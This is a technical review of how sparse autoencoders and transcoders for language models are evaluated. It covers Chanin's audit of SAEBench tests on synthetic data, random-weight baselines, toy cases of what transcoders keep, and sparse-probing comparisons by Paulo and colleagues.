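1. Decide which features are active. A few are common and most are rare, and on average 34 are active at once.
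2. Give each active feature a random strength.
3. Add up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset.

Two-thirds of the features belong to trees that imitate hierarchies of concepts, such as "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature can be active only if its parent is, and two features with the same parent are never active together. This structure creates the conditions for feature absorption.

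Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven values of L0 from 15 to 45. One design, Matching Pursuit, selects latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of true features, to mimic real language models, which probably also have more features than any SAE has latents.

Two measures compare an SAE with the true features. The first, GT-MCC (ground-truth mean correlation coefficient), looks only at the decoder. It pairs each decoder column with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and then averages over the pairs:

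GT-MCC = average of |wⱼ · dᵢ| over the matched pairs

Here wⱼ is a decoder column and dᵢ is a feature direction, both of length one. Because each feature can be used only once, duplicate latents lower the score. If A and B are the only features, and two latents both have a similarity of 0.9 with A and 0.1 with B, one latent has to be paired with B and GT-MCC is 0.5.

The second measure, GT-F1, checks whether latents fire at the right times. It matches each latent with its closest feature and computes the latent's F1 as a detector of that feature. Suppose a feature is active on 100 activations, and its latent fires on 90 of those and on 60 others. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.72.

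Chanin then created 92 artificial probing tasks. In some, the probe has to detect whether a single feature is active, and in others it has to detect a combination such as "(feature 12 and feature 123) or feature 1,037", since a human concept may not correspond to one feature in the model. He assumed that each SAE would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, and used tasks about the rarer ones as a control, because an SAE shouldn't score well on features it has no latents for.

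For each type of task, he ranked the 35 SAEs by probing accuracy and by true quality, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Probing tasks | GT-MCC: k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | GT-F1: k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.46 | −0.22 |
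| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 | −0.35 | −0.58 | −0.37 |
| Combination of rare features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

Sparse probing tracks GT-MCC fairly well. At k = 1, the setting that SAEBench emphasizes, the correlations for the first three types of task range from 0.48 to 0.70. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.70 means that sparse probing ranks about three out of four pairs of SAEs in the same order as GT-MCC, and 0.48 means about two out of three. Sparse probing is therefore useful for comparing many SAEs, but it is weak evidence about which of two particular SAEs is better.

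The best k depends on the task. When the task involves a combination of features, the probe needs several latents, so the correlation rises with k. For single features, the correlation drops at k = 16. Almost every SAE exceeds 99% accuracy there, although GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79, so small chance differences in accuracy determine the ranking.

The correlations with GT-F1 are weaker, probably because sparse probing doesn't penalize a latent for firing too often. GT-MCC doesn't penalize this much either. It rises slightly with L0 or levels off, whereas GT-F1 falls at high L0 for most designs. Chanin counts a test as successful if it tracks either measure, which is a lenient criterion if you need latents to fire only when the concept is present.

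L0 may also account for some of the correlation with GT-MCC. If both probing accuracy and GT-MCC rise with L0, they will be correlated across the 35 SAEs even if higher probing accuracy doesn't indicate a better SAE at a given L0. Correlations among SAEs with the same L0 would show how much this matters.

### How far the synthetic result generalizes

Chanin repeated the experiment on three variants of the artificial data, each time with only five trained SAEs and one random set of tasks. For tasks about single common features at k = 16, the correlation with GT-MCC was 1.00 when features were active 1.5 times as often, 0.90 when their strengths varied more and 0.00 when they were active half as often. Chanin doesn't regard the last result as a failure of the test, because GT-MCC rose and fell with L0 on that variant. But a good measure should track true quality when it falls as well as when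 it rises. Both the zero and the perfect correlation are weak evidence, because each comes from five SAEs.

The control also worked less well on two of the variants. When features were active more often or their strengths varied more, the correlation for single rare features rose to about 0.7, though this figure also includes three deliberately damaged SAEs and one perfect one. Chanin suggests that when rare features are active often enough, a probe can detect them indirectly through latents for features that occur with them, so an SAE can get credit for a concept it doesn't represent.

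Training settings also matter. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs had the highest GT-MCC and GT-F1 at most values of L0. Korznikov and colleagues trained four SAE designs on the same benchmark with their own settings and measured how well the latents matched true features, using a measure similar to GT-MCC. TopK scored highest, with 0.825 at an L0 of 100, and Matryoshka scored lowest, with 0.375. The two studies' rankings probably differ because of the training settings, or because theTopK and Matryoshka scores come from a measure that doesn't require each latent to match a different feature. A ranking of designs on artificial data is therefore less definitive than the known features might suggest.

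The artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* may also be too simple, because every feature in it is a single direction, while some concepts in real models may have a more complicated geometry. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, so there is no way to know which settings would make the artificial data realistic.

### Scores during training

For the third part of the audit, Chanin went back to Gemma 2 2B and saved checkpoints of SAEs during training. On a good test, an SAE's score should improve as it trains, and the differences in score between SAEs should be larger than the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next.

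The first group contained four deliberately different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with one of each type at an L0 of 50 and the other at 100. Scores on both versions of sparse probing rose steadily during training. To measure how well a test separates the SAEs, Chanin divided the standard deviation of their average scores by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints, after removing the smooth trend.

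| Test | Separation between SAEs divided by fluctuation |
|---|---|
| Squared reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 to 16 | 5.4–6.6 |
| Default sparse probing, k = 1 | 4.2 |
| Default sparse probing, k = 10 | 2.8 |
| RAVEL | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |

Of the tests that try to measure more than reconstruction, sae-probes was the best at separating the SAEs. Squared error separated them much more clearly, but this doesn't make it a better measure of quality. In *SynthSAEBench*, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both ground-truth measures.

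The second group was harder and closer to what researchers usually compare. It contained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes, from one to four, the training used at each step. Chanin trained each version with three seeds, which let him divide the variation in each score into three parts:

| Test at k = 1 | Due to version | Due to training seed | Due to checkpoint |
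|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Default sparse probing | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the version accounted for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. Sae-probes exceeded 20% at k = 1 and k = 5, but not at k = 2, 10 or 16. There is no obvious reason for it to succeed at k = 5 but not at k = 2, so the results at k = 1 and k = 5 may partly be luck.

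On the default test at k = 1, a different version scored best with each training seed. That would happen fairly often by chance even if the test had some signal, but the table also shows that the score depended far more on the seed than on the version. A researcher who trained each version once and ran the default test would have chosen a winner more or less at random.

The tests also agreed much less when the SAEs were similar. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 for the four different SAEs and 0.08 for the four Matryoshka versions. Both figures are rough because each ranking has only four entries, and Chanin could train each of the four different SAEs only once.

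### The two ablation tests

SCR and TPP, the two tests that remove latents and measure the effect on a probe, did worst in the audit.

TPP scores for the synthetic SAEs had almost no correlation with GT-MCC when the test removed 10 latents, its usual setting. When it removed 50 or more, the scores of all four SAEs in the first training group fell during training. A perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When SCR removed 500 latents, its correlation with GT-MCC was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. At its usual setting of 10 latents, SCR scores also fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR.

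### Reconciling the two studies

Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well on artificial data, but partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on a real model. Both results can hold partly because a correlation depends on the order of the scores, not their level. If random SAEs score 0.74 and trained ones score between 0.80 and 0.86, the test could still rank every SAE correctly, even though the random ones score nearly as high.

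Chanin's appendices contain a direct test of this on a real model. He replaced the weights of the narrower Gemma Scope SAE with random ones and adjusted the threshold for firing so that L0 stayed at about 125:

| Test | Original SAE | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Default sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
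| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 |

(Chanin used a reduced version of several tests here. The original SAE's sae-probes score is also well above the 0.806 that he measured at k = 5 in his noise study, so the scores are best compared only within the table.)

On both probing tests, the random SAE scored more than 11 points lower, a gap many times larger than the noise. Its scores are still high enough that, as Chanin warns, someone might mistake it for a weak but meaningful SAE.

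The two studies agree closely when we compare their random encoders. At the same layer and k, the Frozen Encoder scored 0.731 with BatchTopK and 0.747 with JumpReLU, about 12 and 10 points below the trained SAEs. The studies differ on RAVEL, where the Frozen Encoder scored 0.641 and Chanin's random SAE scored 0.291. The gap makes sense because RAVEL uses the decoder, and the Frozen Encoder had a trained one.

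Random detectors score lower than trained ones but still do well, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to chance matches in a large dictionary. Chance matches may explain why random SAEs score well above 0.5, but they can't explain a trained SAE's whole score, because Chanin's random SAE had as many latents as the original and scored much lower.

The Frozen Encoder, with 73,728 latents, and Chanin's random SAE, with 16,384, had similar scores, but this doesn't show how much chance contributes. The best match among random directions improves very slowly as their number grows, by less than 10% between these two sizes, so we wouldn't expect a clear difference. A better experiment would be to run the same tasks on random encoders with, for example, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 latents.

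Averaging could also help random latents. A latent that responds only slightly more to French than to English might look reliable after averaging over 128 tokens. But averaging can't be the only reason for the random latents' scores, because the random SAE also scored 0.745 on sae-probes, which uses a single token.

A third possibility is that the concepts in these tests are easy to detect. A change of language or topic probably affects activations in many directions at once, so a random direction has a good chance of picking up some of it. In the artificial data, each feature has only one direction, and random directions are nearly perpendicular to it. This would explain why the random baselines are so strong on real models, and it fits the 84% accuracy of an ordinary probe on the untrained Pythia-1B. But neither study measured how many directions each tested concept affects, so this is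 a conjecture.

The Frozen Decoder needs a further explanation, because its detectors did learn. Korznikov and colleagues suggest, but haven't confirmed, that its encoder learns to select useful combinations from a large set of random directions. If they are right, an SAE can have fairly good detectors and a meaningless decoder.

That possibility limits what we can conclude from the correlation with GT-MCC. GT-MCC measures only the decoder and sparse probing only the encoder, so the two scores can agree only if the encoder and decoder improve together. They usually do in ordinary training, and all 35 SAEs used to compute the correlations were trained that way. But if the decoder is frozen at random values, only the encoder can improve, and GT-MCC on the artificial data would stay at about 0.15 however good the encoder became.

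GT-MCC can also fail to detect a broken connection between the encoder and decoder. Shuffling the decoder columns doesn't affect GT-MCC, because the set of directions stays the same. It doesn't affect sparse probing either, so the two measures would still agree even though the SAE could no longer reconstruct anything.

Training the three baselines on the *SynthSAEBench* data would test these explanations, because it would show both their probing scores and how well they recovered the true features. If a Frozen Decoder scored nearly as well as a trained SAE on this data too, sparse probing would indicate quality only among normally trained SAEs. If it scored much worse, the more likely explanation would be that the real-world concepts are easy to probe for.

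For new designs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data and reporting the gaps separately for each test, over several seeds if possible. For sparse probing, the gap to the Frozen Encoder is the most useful because it measures how much the detectors gained from training. The same procedure would work for transcoders, but Korznikov and colleagues did not run it on any and do not claim that the gaps would be similar.

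## What a transcoder is trained to keep

Sparse probing uses only the encoder, so a researcher can run it on a transcoder just as on an SAE and put both scores in one table. But the two are trained with different losses, so a latent that predicts a label is learned for different reasons in each, and equal scores need not mean the same thing.

### Two losses

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* describes SAEs and transcoders as differing "only in their training objective". An SAE on the MLP's output has the same target as a transcoder, MLP(x), so their errors are directly comparable, as *DifFRACT* (2026) points out in a comparison of the two on an image-generation model. The SAE's encoder takes MLP(x) as input, while the transcoder's takes x.

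The loss determines which concepts are worth giving a latent. Suppose a concept is present on half of all tokens and adds a vector of length s to the activation on those tokens. Without a latent for the concept, the best an SAE can do is use its fixed offset to add half of that vector on every token, which leaves an average squared error of s²/4. This error is 0.25 for s = 1 but only 0.0025 for s = 0.1. An SAE therefore reduces its loss most by representing concepts that account for a lot of the variance in its input, whether or not the model uses them.

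For a transcoder, the error from dropping a concept depends on the length of the change the concept makes to the MLP's output. Dropping a concept with s = 1 in x adds no error if the concept doesn't affect that output. Dropping one with s = 0.1 adds 0.25 if it changes the output by a vector of length 1. A transcoder can therefore drop a concept that is prominent in x and keep a faint one, while an SAE on the same x does the opposite.

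A skip transcoder changes the incentives again. Its output is

Dz + Sx + d

where z holds the usual sparse latents, d is a fixed offset and S is a square matrix of learned weights. In Gemma 2 2B, where x has 2,304 entries, S has about 5.3 million weights. The sparsity penalty applies only to z, so using S is free. Any part of the MLP's behaviour that is a fixed linear function of x can go through S, and the latents have to supply only the rest. If the MLP merely copies or rescales a concept, the concept can appear in the skip transcoder's output without appearing in its latents.

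### A toy case

A small example shows how much probe scores can differ even when every dictionary is perfect by its own standard. Its figures are calculated from the definitions, not measured in an experiment.

Let the MLP's input hold three independent yes/no facts, each true half the time:

x = a·u + b·v + c·w

Here a, b and c are 1 or 0, and u, v and w are perpendicular directions of length one. The MLP outputs a vector m if a and b are both true, and zero otherwise. Suppose each dictionary learns the simplest perfect solution:

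- An SAE on the input has one latent for each fact.
- An SAE on the output has one latent, which is active when m is present.
- A transcoder also has one latent, ReLU(a + b − 1), with m as its decoder column. The latent is 1 if both facts are true and 0 otherwise.

On balanced test data, the best probes have these accuracies:

| What the probe must predict | Input SAE | Output SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
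| c, k = 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| a, k = 1 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| "a and b", k = 1 | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| "a and b", k = 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The negatives for "a and b" divide equally into three cases: only a is true, only b is true, or neither is. The input SAE's latent for a is active on every positive and on a third of the negatives, so it classifies 5/6 (83%) of the examples correctly. Adding the latent for b fixes the remaining errors. In the row for a, the transcoder's latent is active on only half of the positives, because b is false on the others.

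The choice of tasks therefore decides which dictionary looks better. The input SAE averages 100% over the three separate facts and the transcoder 67%, but the transcoder leads by 17 points on "a and b" with one latent. The standard probing tasks test for properties such as a text's language or topic, which were not chosen because a particular MLP computes them. A low transcoder score on such a task may accurately reflect that the MLP does nothing with the concept.

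The transcoder's loss neither rewards nor penalizes keeping c. With room for a second latent, a transcoder could split "a and b" into ReLU(a + b + c − 2), which is active when all three facts are true, and ReLU(a + b − c − 1), which is active when a and b are true and c is false. Both latents write m. The error and the sparsity penalty are the same as before, but a probe can now predict c with 62.5% accuracy.

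Real transcoders may keep more than this by accident. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with about 262,000 latents on Gemma 3 4B and compared the encoders with their random starting weights. In their TopK transcoders, the latents that did not match any of the model's neurons still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their starting directions. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the latents that still fired had moved much further. SAEs with random encoders did surprisingly well on sparse probing in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, so some of a transcoder's score could come from directions that training hardly changed. Running the same probes on the untrained encoder would show how much of the score comes from those directions.

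### When the MLP passes a fact through

Now let the MLP also copy c into its output, along a new direction n that is perpendicular to m:

MLP(x) = (a and b)·m + c·n

A plain transcoder needs a second latent for c, because dropping c would now leave an error. A skip transcoder can set S to turn w into n, so it needs no latent for c.

| What the probe must predict, k = 1 | Input SAE | Output SAE | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
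|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| "a and b" | 83% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both transcoders reproduce the MLP perfectly. The skip transcoder scores at chance on c only because the probe's input includes its latents but not its skip path. A low score is therefore harder to interpret for a skip transcoder than for a plain one, since the MLP may still be using the concept.

The skip path can also change which latent the transcoder learns for "a and b". Because ReLU(t) = t + ReLU(−t) for any number t, the skip path and offset can supply a + b − 1, leaving one latent, ReLU(1 − a − b), which is active when neither fact is true. When each fact is true half the time, this solution is as accurate and sparse as one with a latent for "a and b", but its latent predicts "a and b" with only 67% accuracy. If each fact is true on only 10% of tokens, a latent for "a and b" is active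 on 1% of tokens and a latent for "neither" on 81%, so the sparsity penalty strongly favours the latent for "a and b". Most concepts in text are rare, so such reversals are probably a problem mainly for very common ones.

### What the encoder can read

A transcoder has one advantage over an SAE on the MLP's output, and it follows from the definitions without any experiment. Just as latents cannot contain more information than the activation they come from, the MLP's output cannot contain more information about a label L than its input does:

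I(L; MLP(x)) ≤ I(L; x)

The transcoder's encoder reads x, while the output SAE's encoder reads MLP(x). Because MLP(x) is computed from x, x has at least as much mutual information with every concept. In the original toy case, x contains three bits of information and MLP(x) only 0.81. The input contains the full one bit about a, whereas the output contains 0.31 bits about a and none about c.

The inequality sets a ceiling for each dictionary but does not determine how close either one gets to it, or how many latents a probe needs. Suppose the MLP outputs m when exactly one of a and b is true. The output SAE can represent this with one latent, so it scores 100% at k = 1. A transcoder can match the MLP with two latents, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), but either one alone predicts "exactly one" with only 75% accuracy. For the narrower concept "a but not b", the transcoder has an exact latent and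 scores 100%, while the output SAE scores 83% because the MLP's output is the same for "a but not b" and "b but not a". Either dictionary can therefore score higher at k = 1, even though the transcoder's input always contains at least as much information.

A transcoder's loss trains it to predict a layer's output, which puts less pressure on it to keep many concepts than an SAE's loss does. The information argument explains much of why it can still match an output SAE on sparse probing. Its encoder starts from a richer vector, and even untrained directions in that vector may predict common labels fairly well. A good score could therefore be due more to where the encoder reads than to what it learned.

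An SAE trained on the MLP's input is a better comparison, because both encoders read the same x. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* used such an SAE to compare how interpretable the latents were, because a latent's activations depend only on its encoder. To compare reconstruction, it used SAEs trained on the MLP's output. It would be more impressive for a transcoder to match an input SAE on general concepts, since the transcoder would have no advantage in information and its training rewards preserving those concepts less.

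Comparing a transcoder with an SAE on the residual stream is less clear-cut, because a gap between them can come from the activations they read as well as from their training losses. In most models, the stream just before the MLP determines both the MLP's input and its output, so it contains at least as much information as either. The MLP usually receives a normalized copy, which omits the stream vector's norm. In the Pythia models, attention and the MLP read the stream in parallel, so the stream after the layer also contains that layer's attention output, which the MLP never received.

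### Which SAEBench tests carry over

SAEBench makes it easy to run a test that does not suit a transcoder. According to its documentation, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the tests can run on any object with an encode function, a decode function and a few settings. A transcoder has both functions, and its input and output vectors have the same length. A researcher could therefore run a test that treats the decoded vector as a copy of x and get a score instead of an error message.

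| Test | What a transcoder needs |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | The correct read point |
| Automated interpretability | The correct read point |
| Loss recovered | Its output in place of the MLP's |
| Unlearning | Edits applied to the MLP's output |
| RAVEL | Edits applied to the MLP's output, and a new baseline |
| Feature absorption | A letter probe trained on the MLP's output |
| SCR and TPP | Edits and probes moved to the MLP's output or later |

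Sparse probing and automated interpretability need only the encoder, so they also work on transcoders if the researcher gives the encoder the right vector. The package for the 113 tasks, *sae probes*, takes a dictionary and the name of one location in the model, which for a transcoder must be the location of its input. The Qwen-3 transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) take the MLP's input after normalization. Giving them the raw residual stream instead would change the scale of every latent's input and could change which latents are active.

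The other tests, in their standard form, are designed for latents that reconstruct their input. Loss recovered is the simplest to adapt. The researcher substitutes the transcoder's output for the MLP's and measures the model's loss. But the scores are comparable only with those of SAEs on the same MLP's output. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0 and substituting a dictionary's output raises it to 2.05. If removing the MLP would raise the loss to 2.2, the score is 0.15/0.20, or 0.75. If the dictionary were a residual-stream SAE and removing the stream would raise the loss to 8.0, the same increase of 0.05 would give a score of 5.95/6.00, or 0.99.

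For unlearning, researchers also need to change only where they apply the edit. They can choose and edit latents as usual, then add the effect to the MLP's output. The same change works for RAVEL, but it makes SAE and transcoder scores harder to compare. Karvonen and colleagues insert the SAE's decoded vector into the residual stream without adding back the reconstruction error, because adding it often lowered the score by about 0.02. This lets an SAE overwrite everything the stream contains about Paris at that token, whereas a transcoder can overwrite only what one MLP adds. If an earlier layer has already added the information that Paris is in France, even a perfect transcoder may be unable to change the country to Japan.

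SCR and TPP fail in a less visible way. For these tests, Karvonen and colleagues do add the reconstruction error back after editing the latents. If the edit changes z to z′, the new vector is

x′ = (Dz′ + d) + [x − (Dz + d)] = x + D(z′ − z)

When the edit sets latent i to zero, x′ is x − zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the latent's decoder column. For an SAE, this removes the part of x that the latent reconstructs. For a transcoder, dᵢ is a direction in the MLP's output, so the edit may subtract something that was never in the input. The valid version is MLP(x) − zᵢdᵢ, with a probe on the MLP's output or on the stream after it. A probe on the stream could still detect gender from what earlier layers added, and the transcoder would then get a low score because of information it does not control. Since Chanin recommends abandoning both tests even for SAEs, they may not be worth adapting.

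The feature absorption metric has a similar mismatch. It compares decoder columns with the activation along a first-letter direction, but in a transcoder the columns describe the MLP's output and the activation comes from its input, so the comparison has no clear meaning. Training the letter probe on MLP(x) would make both refer to the output. But an MLP may add no first-letter information, which would leave few tokens to score, and the transcoder could then appear free of absorption only because there was nothing to absorb.

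### Judging a transcoder by fidelity

The main argument for judging a transcoder by its fidelity is that researchers use it as a stand-in for the MLP. In circuit analysis, they calculate how much latent i in one layer contributes directly to latent j in a later one:

contribution = zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here eⱼ is the later latent's row of encoder weights. If zᵢ is 3 and the dot product is 0.2, the contribution is 0.6. The dot product is the same for every text, so *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* can describe connections between latents both in general and on a single example. But the result describes the language model only if the transcoders compute roughly what the MLPs do. Sparse probing doesn't test dᵢ, so a transcoder with excellent probing scores could give a completely wrong circuit.

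In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model in which they could check this. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active on a token, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. An SAE assumes this structure, yet SAEs on the output recovered the vectors less well than transcoders did. They argue that an SAE can get a low error with directions that are geometrically convenient but do not match the computation, while a transcoder cannot because it has to reproduce the MLP's behaviour across the whole range of inputs.

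That last claim is too strong, because a transcoder has to match the MLP only on the inputs that occur in training. Suppose that in ordinary text, c is true exactly when a and b are both true. A transcoder for the first toy MLP with one latent for c and the decoder column m then reproduces every output on that text perfectly. A probe for "a and b" would also score 100% on that text. But if someone edits the model's activations to remove c, the transcoder's output disappears while the MLP's does not change.

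Comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small input changes can detect this. An MLP's Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output entry changes per small change in each input entry. With ReLU latents, a plain transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of dᵢeᵢᵀ over the active latents, and a skip transcoder adds S to that sum on every token. Jacobian alignment is the cosine similarity between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's, with each matrix flattened into a vector. When all three facts are true in the example, the MLP's Jacobian is m(u + v)ᵀ and the transcoder's is mwᵀ. Since w is perpendicular to u and v, the alignment is zero even though the reconstruction is perfect.

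Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an alignment of about 0.3 between a public transcoder and the layer 22 MLP of Gemma 3 4B. Two unrelated random matrices of that size would almost always score within 0.01 of zero. The transcoder has therefore captured some of the MLP's computation, but 0.3 is far from a match. The measure covers only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test whether the transcoder and the MLP respond alike to larger interventions.

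Shabalin and Piotrowski distinguish two measures of fidelity. Reconstruction is the error in the MLP's output, and replacement is the effect on the whole model's predictions. They measure replacement with KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. In one experiment, they kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction to the result. Adding a skip path from the MLP's input reduced the reconstruction error further but did not improve KL divergence. If skip transcoders behave similarly, a better reconstruction score might not mean that the transcoder captures more of what affects the model's answers.

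Fidelity also doesn't measure whether people can understand the latents. The original MLP reproduces itself perfectly, but its neurons are hard to interpret, which is why researchers train transcoders. A transcoder has to be faithful and have latents that someone can label.

### Why probing is still useful

Sparse probing helps researchers label latents. A researcher who finds a latent in a circuit needs to know what makes it fire, and can check a guess on labelled texts. Probing can also find latents for concepts that the MLP computes, such as "a and b" in the toy case. A transcoder may do better on these concepts than an SAE trained on the MLP's input.

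A low score is hard to interpret, but an ordinary linear probe on the MLP's output can help. If that probe does well, the transcoder's target contains the concept, and representing it somewhere would have helped the transcoder match that target.

| Ordinary probe on MLP(x) | Sparse probe on transcoder latents | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The latents capture something that the MLP outputs |
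| Good | Poor | The transcoder lost the concept, spread it over many latents or sent it through a skip path |
| Poor | Good | The MLP uses the concept to compute something else, or the latents detect it by accident |
| Poor | Poor | This MLP may do little with the concept |

The third row can occur even in a perfect transcoder. If the MLP uses a and b only to compute whether exactly one of them is true, its output contains no information about a alone, so an ordinary probe for a is at chance. But the transcoder has one latent for "a but not b" and another for "b but not a", and together they predict a with 75% accuracy.

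Shabalin and Piotrowski object that sparse probing and its variants are not the right way to measure how well transcoders represent concepts, because in their phrase-detection results, neurons with excellent AUCs were almost never most active on the phrases they predicted. They found this only by looking up the text on which each selected neuron or latent was most active.

This extra step can distinguish transcoders that probing cannot. On Qwen 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared a plain TopK transcoder with one trained by the Matryoshka method. The two had identical AUCs for detecting phrases, but the text that most strongly activated the selected latent contained the target phrase in 21.7% of cases for the Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for the plain one.

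## Transcoders and SAEs scored on SAEBench

In January 2025, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose ran three of the SAEBench tests on SAEs and transcoders for the same models. Their paper, *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, also introduced the skip transcoder and recommended that researchers replace SAEs on MLP outputs with skip transcoders. The claim in the title is about automated interpretability scores. The sparse probing results were closer, and which type scored higher depended on the model.

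### The dictionaries and the tests

Paulo and colleagues compared dictionaries for three language models. For Pythia-160M, they trained an SAE, a plain transcoder and a skip transcoder at each of six layers. For the other two models, they trained only SAEs and skip transcoders, at eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B and four layers of Gemma 2 2B. All the dictionaries used TopK and were trained on 8 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Karvonen and colleagues used for the SAEs they trained for SAEBench.

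Paulo and colleagues trained each SAE on the output of an MLP, so its reconstruction errors are directly comparable with those of the transcoder for the same MLP.

The three SAEBench tests were reconstruction, sparse probing and feature absorption. Paulo and colleagues must have used the December 2024 trial version, because the revised version came out two months after their paper.

They ran their own interpretability tests, which work much like SAEBench's. Karvonen and colleagues based the SAEBench test partly on a scoring method from Paulo's earlier work. Transcoder latents scored significantly higher than SAE latents, which is the main evidence for the paper's title. Adding the skip path made no difference to interpretability.

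### Reconstruction and loss

Paulo and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the MLP's output each dictionary explained, and how much the language model's loss rose when the dictionary's output replaced the MLP's. These are the averages over layers:

| Model | Dictionary | Variance explained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 85.5% | 1.0% |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 83.6% | 1.2% |
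| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 89.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 70.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 81.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 73.6% | 0.5% |

The skip transcoder explained more variance than the SAE at all 18 layers. It also raised the loss less at 15 layers and tied with the SAE at the other three.

On Pythia, the only model with all three kinds of dictionary, the whole advantage comes from the skip path. The plain transcoder did slightly worse than the SAE on both measures at every layer except layer 0, where they tied. An output SAE's encoder receives the vector it has to rebuild, while a transcoder has to predict it, which may explain the small disadvantage. But Korznikov and colleagues gave their SAEs the same advantage in *Sparse Transformer*, and the transcoders still did better in every configuration.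 *DifFRACT* compared the two on an image-generation model and found transcoders as good as output SAEs or modestly better in all six settings.

The skip transcoder's variance explained includes the skip path's contribution, so its lead can't be credited entirely to its latents. At layer 4 of Pythia, the plain transcoder explained 74.3% of the variance and the skip transcoder 87.4%. Also reporting how much the skip path explains by itself would give a fairer picture of the latents. If a purely linear fit to the MLP explained 60% of the variance, the latents would be responsible for only the remaining 27 points.

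The Gemma SAEs explained between 16.5% and 21.6% of the variance, far less than the SAEs for the other two models. Even the SAEs with random encoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* explained about 48%, though they were trained on Gemma's residual stream, which may be easier to reconstruct. Yet the Gemma SAEs raised the model's loss by only 1.5% on average. Perhaps most of the variance in these MLP outputs has little effect on the model's predictions, or removing one of these MLPs entirely would barely raise the loss. Measuring the loss with the MLP removed would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, Gemma's SAEs may be a weak baseline for reconstruction.

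### Sparse probing by layer

The table gives sparse probing accuracy in percent. It leaves out layer 12 of Llama and layer 22 of Gemma, for which only one of the two scores is available.

| Model and layer | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Skip transcoder minus SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, layer 0 | 71.9 | 66.1 | 69.3 | −2.6 |
| Pythia, layer 2 | 59.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 | +6.2 |
| Pythia, layer 4 | 67.7 | 67.3 | 69.4 | +1.7 |
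| Pythia, layer 6 | 65.9 | 69.5 | 69.9 | +4.0 |
| Pythia, layer 8 | 68.3 | 67.4 | 71.6 | +3.3 |
| Pythia, layer 10 | 69.0 | 71.0 | 73.7 | +4.7 |
| Llama, layer 0 | 69.9 | – | 69.5 | −0.4 |
| Llama, layer 2 | 69.5 | – | 72.4 | +2.9 |
| Llama, layer 4 | 70.9 | – | 74.5 | +3.6 |
| Llama, layer 6 | 68.7 | – | 69.9 | +1.2 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 72.2 | – | 69.9 | −2.3 |
| Llama, layer 10 | 74.9 | – | 73.6 | −1.3 |
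| Llama, layer 14 | 71.1 | – | 75.3 | +4.2 |
| Gemma, layer 10 | 71.5 | – | 70.6 | −0.9 |
| Gemma, layer 14 | 80.0 | – | 76.0 | −4.0 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 78.9 | – | 75.2 | −3.7 |

On Pythia, the SAEs average 67.1, the transcoders 68.1 and the skip transcoders 70.0. The skip transcoders lead 72.2 to 71.0 on Llama, but the SAEs lead 76.8 to 73.9 on Gemma.

The two omitted layers are unlikely to change which architecture has the higher average for each model. To tie the SAE's average on Gemma, the skip transcoder would have to beat it by 8.6 points at layer 22, more than twice the largest gap at the other three layers. To tie on Llama, the SAE would have to lead by 7.9 points at layer 12, which is also far larger than any other gap for that model.

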